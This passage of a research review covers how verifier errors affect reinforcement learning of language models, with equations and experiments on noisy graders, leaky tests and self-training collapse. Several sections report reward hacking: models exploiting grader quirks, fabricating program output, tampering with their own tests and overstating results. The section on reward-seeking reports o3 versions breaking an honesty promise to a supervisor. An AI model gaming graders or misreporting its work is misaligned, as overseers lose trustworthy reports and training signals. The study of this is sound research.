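Another remedy is to make the proposal easier to check. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *What Proves You Wrong* that free-form judgements of research ideas vary with writing style and presentation order. Their benchmark requires every proposal to state in advance what result would prove it wrong. In 1,200 blind comparisons, the benchmark produced a stable ranking of four models, and the differences came mainly from the quality of the proposed tests. Stating this result in advance gives judges something more definite to assess, though a stable ranking doesn't show that the winning ideas would succeed.

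Models also have trouble assessing their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Although such gains can be measured objectively, the agents' write-ups overstated their results. A training loop that rewarded these agents based on their own accounts of success would reward exaggeration.

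*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents spent six days on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering, but made little progress on the questions and misjudged how good the work had to be for publication. The researchers call their findings tentative and plan to enlarge the sample.

### What predicts a useful gap

The clearest predictor of gains from self-correction is whether an answer can be compared with explicit criteria. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how checkable the answers were for each type of question in BBEH. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction, compared with 0.54 for ratings of how much reasoning a question needed. Film recommendations scored low on both ratings and gained little or nothing from self-correction. Because models supplied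 the ratings, Stav and colleagues treat these figures as only indicative.

Explicit criteria help only if the model can apply them, as the Sudoku results show. The gap also depends on why the model goes wrong. A calculation slip leaves a trace that a careful review can find, but a missing fact doesn't, and a misconception is likely to mislead the model again when it checks. As with any verifier, checking helps only if the model's answers to the same question vary in quality.

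The exact limits that Song and colleagues found are out of date. Their results on arithmetic, Sudoku, trivia and cross-verification come from models released by 2024, and the claim that models can't correct their own reasoning dates from 2023. The trend with pretraining compute and the model size needed for Sudoku may not hold for current reasoning models. The newer studies of facts and self-correction cover models up to early 2026, and only Zyskind's test includes one from the GPT-6 generation.

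Old benchmarks may also be too easy to show how much current models can gain by checking themselves. Gemini 3 Pro already solved 97% of the SAT problems on the first attempt. A useful test would need problems that current models often get wrong but can still check, and would need to compare self-checking with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

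## How many scoring errors training can withstand

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful for training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics and code. In one study, a rule-based checker for competition mathematics rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's $J$, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the model. One round of filtering improves the generator whenever $J$ is positive. Reinforcement learning applies the verifier's verdicts over hundreds or thousands of updates, which gives errors more chances to average out or accumulate.

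### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how verifier errors affect GRPO, the algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Their simplest model follows a single prompt. Let $b$ be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong. The verifier accepts a share

$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-b) + \text{FPR}\; b = \text{TPR} - J\,b$$

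of all answers. GRPO subtracts this average from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Since right answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, their average scores after this step are

$$\text{right: } \frac{J\,b}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{J\,(1-b)}{\sigma}.$$

The advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is therefore $J/\sigma$. In the earlier filtering example, the generator was right 40% of the time and the verifier accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. Right answers score +0.6 on average and wrong ones −0.4, a difference of 1. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be about 2.

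The next step turns this advantage into a speed of learning. Averaged over many samples, an update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer, $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, by $\eta\, b(1-b)\,J/\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $b(1-b)$ is small when almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, because there is then little to compare. A small change in the log-odds changes $b$ itself by $b(1-b)$ times as much, so the factor appears twice:

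$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\; b^2(1-b)^2 .$$

Nothing on the right-hand side except $J$ can be negative, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome:

- If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. Errors slow this down but don't change where it ends.
- If $J$ is zero, the share has no tendency to change, although random sampling can make it drift.
- If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

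Under this equation, as with filtering, a generator that starts with no right answers never improves, even with a perfect verifier, because $(1-b)^2$ is zero. Progress is also very slow when the success rate is very low. With a perfect verifier, it is about 127 times slower on a prompt that the generator gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right 50% of the time.

Verifier errors hurt most on these hard prompts. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, and the example verifier does halve the speed of learning when the generator is right 40% of the time. But at a success rate of 1%, the equation gives a learning speed about nine times slower than with a perfect verifier. This is the contamination trap again, because false acceptances far outnumber the rare right answers.

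The claim that errors affect only the speed of training depends on having no KL penalty. With one, training settles where the reward balances the pull of the reference model, and a smaller $J$ leaves it closer to that model. In KL-regularised learning without GRPO's normalisation, the odds of a right answer are eventually multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$. Starting from a success rate of 40% with $\beta = 0.5$, a perfect verifier leads to 83% and a verifier with $J = 0.5$ leads to 64%, however long training lasts. The penalty also prevents a total collapse when $J$ is negative, but it can't make a misleading verifier useful. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit-First VAPO* that clipping and KL penalties can shrink an update that points in the wrong direction but cannot reverse it.

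### Deliberate errors in grading code

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 problems with unit tests, eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated the tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

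| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, the model improved whenever $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and lost almost all its ability when it was −0.1. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that errors affect only how fast the model improves. The runs with errors were still improving when training stopped, but none had caught up with the error-free run, and nobody checked whether they would.

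At the same $J$ of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones. The equation predicts this when most attempts fail. For a problem with a 13% success rate, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 if all the errors are wrongful rejections and 0.7 if they are all wrongful acceptances. Rad and colleagues instead explain the finding with a result about late training, in which the share of wrong answers eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer and as $1/t$ if it sometimes does. But that result implies that wrongful *rejections* do more damage once the generator is nearly always right.

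The equation also fails to predict how fast the model collapsed. For a problem with a 13% success rate, it implies that unlearning at $J = -0.1$ should start about 15 times more slowly than learning with a perfect verifier. In the experiment, the model lost 12.6 points in the time it took the error-free run to gain 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a deteriorating model writes longer responses. The software cuts off any that exceed the length limit and gives them zero, which would lower the effective $J$ further.

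### How much random error is too much

Training also tolerated many random errors in most other experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, so wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right ones earned 0. The model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Since training pushed it towards wrong answers on 40% of questions, it must have benefited from learning that carries over between questions, which an analysis that treats each prompt separately leaves out. But it started from only 4.8%, so some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format. With the rewards reversed for half the questions, $J$ is zero on average, and the model learned nothing.

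The same treatment made a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapse when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, although an average $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. How errors are distributed also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing all the verdicts on up to 15% of problems lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, using a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss may have come from the training setup.

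Some models improve when $J$ is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping in the training algorithm strengthens patterns the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising score on an old benchmark is not enough to show that a verifier works.

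If developers know a checker's error rates, they can adjust the training updates to compensate. Cai and colleagues estimated how often a rule-based checker rejected right answers by sending about a tenth of its rejections to a small model for a second opinion. When the checker's mistakes depended on the format of the answer, adjusting for the estimated rate raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. The method failed in a later experiment by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The resulting errors reward mistakes the model already tends to make, so they are not random.

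### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is *systematic* if it depends on a feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word. The generator can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the error rate can change greatly during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with sums of decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They started with a perfect verifier, added one kind of error at a time, and trained models from the Qwen3 and OLMo3 families.

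Wrongful rejections mostly did limited harm. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the model first learned to avoid that format, then learned arithmetic and reached nearly the same accuracy as without errors. Wrongful acceptances were more dangerous. In one experiment, the verifier also accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth update, the verifier accepted almost everything, so more precise answers earned little extra reward and the model's accuracy levelled off.

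Gupta and Joshi report two further experiments in which the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. Without scoring errors, accuracy was 85.6%. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it to working that was mostly correct, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was associated with computer code, the model wrote something resembling a program and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

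This can happen even if the error is very rare at first. Suppose that 1% of responses contain the word, and that the generator gets 40% of other responses right and is slow to improve. The verifier accepts every response with the word and the correct 40% of the rest, so each round of filtering multiplies the odds of the word by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The word appears in half of all responses after five rounds and in 99% after ten. If responses with the word are right as often as the others, accuracy stays at 40%, and learning stops because nearly every response is rewarded. If they are always wrong, accuracy falls below 1%, even though the verifier accepted fewer than 2% of wrong answers at the start and had a $J$ of 0.98.

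With a fixed $J$, the equation would predict almost perfect learning here. It holds at each moment if $J is updated, but a developer who measures $J$ only before training cannot foresee how it will change. Egashira and colleagues found that the extra reward for responses with the feature and the feature's initial frequency together predict the damage. When a word caused the verifier to err only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In the calculation above, such a word would raise the odds by a factor of 1.75 per round at first, but its advantage would shrink as the generator got better at the task.

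A verifier with a lower overall error rate can be worse for training. Training collapsed with a verifier that accepted a lopsided range of wrong answers around the true value, but only levelled off with one that accepted a symmetric range, even though the second verifier made more errors in total.

When training would otherwise have plateaued, using a perfect verifier for one update in every ten was enough for the model to keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier for every second update, and even then the model kept producing the feature that fooled the other verifier.

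These errors were artificial, but language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. Some accept nearly empty responses. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against one such judge, and five of them collapsed within about 170 updates, mostly into empty answers. Whether this happens also depends on the generator. Khalifa and colleagues studied models that could tamper with their own tests, and only two of eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began to cheat within 100 updates and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

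### Leaky unit tests

Most real test suites accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same wrong programs every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks for 400 updates. One copy's reward came from the three or so tests that normally come with each task, and the other's came from about 105 automatically generated tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds.

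The weaker tests inflated the reward but did little measurable harm. The model that trained on them earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 new tasks, graded with the stricter tests, it scored 0.2 points lower. With 95% confidence, the true difference was below 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as acceptable. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests didn't grow during training, even when training continued to 800 updates.

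Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the stricter tests. About 48% contained errors. The others usually failed for different reasons, such as defective extra tests or inputs that the task didn't allow. For nine of the eleven most persistent errors, among incorrect programs that passed the reward tests, the untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models did. Training seems to have preserved mistakes that the models already made rather than taught them to fool the tests.

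The most likely reason Zhang's results differ from Egashira and colleagues' is that no single trick worked on every task in Zhang's study. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted the same word on every question, so each success made the next one more likely. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one task is useless for the next. The most persistent error in Zhang's study came from 55 programs, all different from one another.

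The result is reassuring only for training of this size. Both copies improved by just 2 to 3 points on new tasks of the same kind, and by less on a second benchmark, so bad tests had little improvement to reduce. Zhang could not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, about a third of the average gain. In an analysis that was not preregistered, scores on new tasks with leaky tests rose 1.6 points less under the weak rewards, though this didn't replicate clearly in two other model families.

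A low-compute check before training did predict where the false rewards would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share of those passing the original tests that failed the stricter ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. On tasks the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Both main patterns held in the other two model families. A developer could use such a check to decide which tests to repair first.

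### Reward models and over-optimisation

Before RLVR, researchers knew from work on RLHF reward models that a model could exploit the scores it was trained on. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

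The shape of this curve depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the gain in true quality was roughly

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\, d) \ \text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$N$ selection peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and falls to zero at 16. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. The curve differs from Rad and colleagues' equation because a reward model's errors are systematic. At first its score and true quality rise together, but a more thorough search for high scores more often finds answers that the reward model overrates.

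Later studies found the same pattern with other learned verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained to score well on a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When researchers reworded the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means much of the gain had come from phrasing. In another study, a small model trained only on rewards from a process reward model fell from 71% to 31% on school arithmetic. When the judge used in training reasoned before it answered, the generator stopped exploiting it in obvious ways, but the generator's responses also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge that was supposed to measure true quality.

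### Learning to please the grader

In these examples, a model can exploit an error without knowing that a verifier exists, because it only has to produce the right feature by chance and earn a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, contrasts such *reward hacking* with *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may behave well, for example by deciding not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice. But it could also look for errors deliberately, and then the fact that an error almost never comes up by chance would offer much less protection.

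A well-behaved reward-seeker is hard to tell apart from a model that just wants to do the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The more a copy's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preferences, the more of a reward-seeker the model is. The researchers avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

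They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to give the grader's preferences more weight as training went on, while the relative weight it gave other authorities changed little.

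The size of the effect should be interpreted cautiously. Before it saw any invented documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. The large change therefore came from believing that the grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that documents about honesty made both copies more honest in general. Comparing the two copies removes much of this bias, since both saw such documents.

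Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, while a version previously rewarded for cheating on tests shifted by 86 points. Rewarding a model for exploiting one verifier may therefore make it more attentive to verifiers in general.

It is unclear how common this is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a single model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

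The variety of training tasks might explain some of the difference between models. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If 100 tasks each reward a different trick, each trick is reinforced in only 1% of the training, whereas working out what the grader rewards can raise reward in all of it. With enough variety, reward-seeking in the toy model outcompetes the individual tricks even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test qualitative arguments quantitatively. If the toy model is right, a developer who adds new tasks and verifiers to stop a model from exploiting any one of them may also give it more reason to learn what graders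 reward.

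## What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts for many rounds

When a model scores its own answers, every update to the generator also changes the verifier, so a score that tracks correctness in the first round may no longer track it by the hundredth. This training can end in three ways. In *saturation*, the scores stop separating better answers from worse ones and accuracy levels off. In a *loss of variety*, the model becomes more reliable on problems it often solves but stops solving some that it used to solve occasionally. In *collapse*, accuracy falls while the scores the model gives itself stay high or keep rising. This kind of collapse is a form of reward hacking and differs from the "model collapse" caused by training on unfiltered output.

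### Votes and confidence as rewards

Most experiments without labels reward either agreement or confidence. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. According to *TTVS* (2026), TTRL uses the same kind of reward as R-Zero, giving 1 to an answer that matches the model's most common answer and 0 to any other. Intuitor, also from 2025, rewards the model's confidence in its own text, so it does not need final answers that can be compared.

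Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer gets the most votes. A verifier that accepts only the winning answer then accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so its Youden's $J$ is 1, even though the model is usually wrong. Under KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$ and a new vote each round, the share of right answers rises from 40% to 64% after one round and 83% after two.

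Now suppose that one wrong answer makes up 45% of the model's answers, the right answer still makes up 40%, and other wrong answers make up the remaining 15%. The vote accepts none of the right answers and three-quarters of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.75. The same training lowers the share of right answers from 40% to 23% and then 10%. Each round also widens the wrong answer's lead, so later votes are even less likely to correct it.

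With few samples, chance can decide the vote. In the first case, the right answer wins the vote about 63% of the time with 16 samples and 82% with 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports steadier training with more samples. But more samples make the second case worse, because the right answer's chance of winning by luck falls from about 40% to about a third.

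*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces the winning answer most strongly when its share of the vote is small. If 90% of the answers agree, each of those answers gets a value of +0.33 after normalisation, but if only 25% agree, each gets +1.73. Its remedy is to reward an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report its figures as 26% of questions on MATH-500 and 73% on the AIME 2024 competition.

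### Why wrong votes often do little harm

TTRL still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, according to Gupta and Joshi. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer was wrong, other wrong answers rarely matched it, so they correctly received no reward.

That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the right answer gets 5% of the responses, the most common wrong answer gets 12%, and many other wrong answers share the rest. The vote then scores 83% of responses correctly, but $J$ is about −0.13, and training on this question alone would make the model worse.

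Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue for looking at the whole batch of questions rather than at each question separately. All questions share the same parameters, and in the paper's measurements a question's own contribution to an update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out. In a batch of 256 questions, 256 unrelated errors of equal size add up to only about 16 times one error, while a push that all the questions share adds up to 256 times the push from one question.

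After correction for sampling noise, updates computed from votes pointed in the same direction as updates computed from an answer key on the same responses from five models. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 of the comparable questions, but the update from votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

The effect of wrong verdicts depends on whether the errors have something in common. Flipping up to 30% of the correct verdicts at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule that gave the wrong verdict to the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones did not. This suggests that votes will fail on widespread misconceptions, or when a model returns to the same questions until their errors build up. Even in Wilson and colleagues' training runs, the model trained with an answer key ended up doing better on new problems.

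### Saturation

Song and colleagues ran rounds of self-verification on school arithmetic with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote solutions, judged each one with a short justification and a yes-or-no verdict, and trained on those it accepted. The generation-verification gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. On harder competition problems, the gap took about four rounds to shrink that far. When a 7B model gave one-word verdicts instead, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

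A developer can detect saturation by measuring the gap on some labelled problems. When the gap is close to zero, the model has nothing to learn from another round. If votes are the reward, the developer can also watch for questions on which every sample agrees, since these provide no training signal for GRPO.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the approach to a limit with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the uncertainty of the generator's ordinary responses, measured as their average negative log-probability. Let $U_v$ be the uncertainty of the responses that the same model selects from several attempts. Lower values stand for greater ability. Sun and colleagues assume that the difference between them, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives both:

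$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b).$$

Here $k$ and $b$ are constants, and $\alpha > \beta$, so the generator improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for $G$ alone, whose solution approaches $b/k$ exponentially. The generator's uncertainty then settles at

$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G(0) - \frac{b}{k}\right).$$

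Suppose $U_s$ starts at 10 and $U_v$ at 6, with $b = 0$. If the verifier never improves ($\beta = 0$), the generator ends at 6, the verifier's starting level. If the verifier improves half as fast as the generator, both end at 2. In this model, the generator can surpass the verifier's starting level only if training also improves the verifier.

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two sets of mathematics problems. The curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This gives their equations only limited support, because an exponential with an adjustable rate and limit fits most quantities that level off smoothly. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, since it falls when a model grows more confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on the competition problems and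 from 73% to 89% on school arithmetic, but these were the same problems used for training. The equations assume that ability only increases, so they can't predict a collapse.

### Loss of variety

Song and colleagues also measured pass@k after each round for the 7B model, and found that it rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5%, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 45%, but with 64 attempts it now solves only one of the two problems, whereas before it would almost always have solved both. A developer who tracks only first attempts will miss this loss.

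Song and colleagues suspect that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers and settles on wrong ones instead. Two control experiments support this. Pass@k did not fall for large $k$ when they filtered the same model's outputs with correct labels, but it still fell when they used the 72B model as the verifier. So repeated training does not itself remove variety, and a stronger verifier does not prevent the loss if it still accepts some wrong answers.

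Gupta and Joshi describe a similar loss under majority voting. Across three models, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and added it for only 0.7%, even though average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes until training failed. They used three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 samples per problem and a very weak KL penalty, and tested the model on other competition problems. At its peak, accuracy roughly doubled on each training set, and on two of the sets this matched the best result from training with an answer key.

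On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then fell sharply, while the run with an answer key kept improving. At 16 problems per update, the model had trained on about half of the 17,398 problems by then, so the decline began before any problem was repeated. On one of the easier sets, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

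After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy is optimal under the voting reward because always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward, while trying to solve hard problems will sometimes produce different answers.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model was answering "1" to almost every problem by the end of training. Its training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

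In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the time accuracy began to fall. Both are signs of collapse that can be measured without labels. A third is the model giving the same final answer to different questions. Agreement among several answers to the *same* question is a less reliable sign. When they trained and tested a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it became nearly unanimous on each problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that, with so few problems, training ran out of disagreements to learn from before the model found the shortcut.

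A model can get worse even when it trains on a small set of problems, if its majority votes are wrong from the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained on AIME 2025, where almost none of its majority answers were right. The share of samples that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

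Confidence rewards have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that He and colleagues tested several rewards based on a model's own outputs on large training sets, and that every one eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. In one run that used majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates while the reward kept rising.

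### Ways to prevent or delay it

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The simplest was to stop early, which required very little outside information. They labelled 1% of the problems, about 170, and stopped training when accuracy on those peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time, so the small sample was enough to decide when to stop.

The second was to use the starting model's votes as fixed labels throughout training. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy, so refreshing the votes had helped little. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the model's success rate, which requires an answer key, or by how many samples agreed, which doesn't. This prevented a collapse through three passes, and accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with an answer key. All these results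 come from one model, which had probably seen some competition problems in its earlier training.

Fixed labels are safer than a fixed scorer. According to Gupta and Joshi, an Intuitor-style model learned to exploit a frozen copy of its confidence score after about 100 updates, while a score that changed with the model kept working for all 150 updates of the test. This is probably because a fixed scorer rates any text, so the model can search for text that the scorer overrates. With fixed labels, only one answer to each question matches the label, however the model words its reasoning.

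Another approach, used in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so a vote can reinforce the reasoning that led to an answer but not the answer itself. The model's accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained with correct labels.

Occasional outside checks help more directly. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), using an answer key to reduce the influence of wrongly labelled samples made collapse much less severe. Gupta and Joshi say that labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when they were chosen at random. In another study they describe, the model learned from the majority answer only if a Lean proof checker confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct labels.

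### How close a model's own verdicts come to an answer key

The most careful comparison of self-training with training on an answer key is *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), from a Google-led team. It uses "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

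The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct", and as wrong if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the rest and used DPO to train the model to prefer the solutions it had judged right. For comparison, they repeated the training with the true solutions in place of the model's verdicts. They trained mostly on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

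| Model and method | Before | Own verdicts | Answer key | Share of the answer key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B, easy puzzles then harder ones | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, with revision | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
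| Qwen2.5-7B, one round | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

Qi and colleagues describe the usual shortfall as 8 to 13 percentage points. That range compares every method for the 4B model with the best result from two stages of training with an answer key. When the number of stages is the same, the shortfall is 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 points after two. The figures for the models' own verdicts are also slightly inflated, because they come from the best of several thresholds for accepting a solution.

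The smallest model gained little because its verdicts barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. On 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 1B model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.02. The 4B model accepted 26 and 21, and its $J$ of 0.10 was enough for a sizeable gain. But size alone doesn't predict the gain, since Qwen2.5-7B improved much less than the 4B Gemma model.

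In the revision method, the model explains what is wrong with a solution, rewrites it up to four times, and learns to prefer an accepted revision to the rejected attempt before it. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision by the 4B model fixed 27 wrong solutions but made 12 right ones wrong. For the 12B model, the method nearly matched the accuracy of the run that used the answer key. That run did not use revision, so combining the two might have raised accuracy further.

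More rounds on the same puzzles brought diminishing returns. The 4B model scored 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three, but the third round helped at only one of the four acceptance thresholds tested. Variety did not shrink, unlike in Song and colleagues' experiments. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the model solved 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds. The loop had saturated without collapsing, though it ran for only three rounds, compared with hundreds of updates in Shafayat and colleagues' runs.

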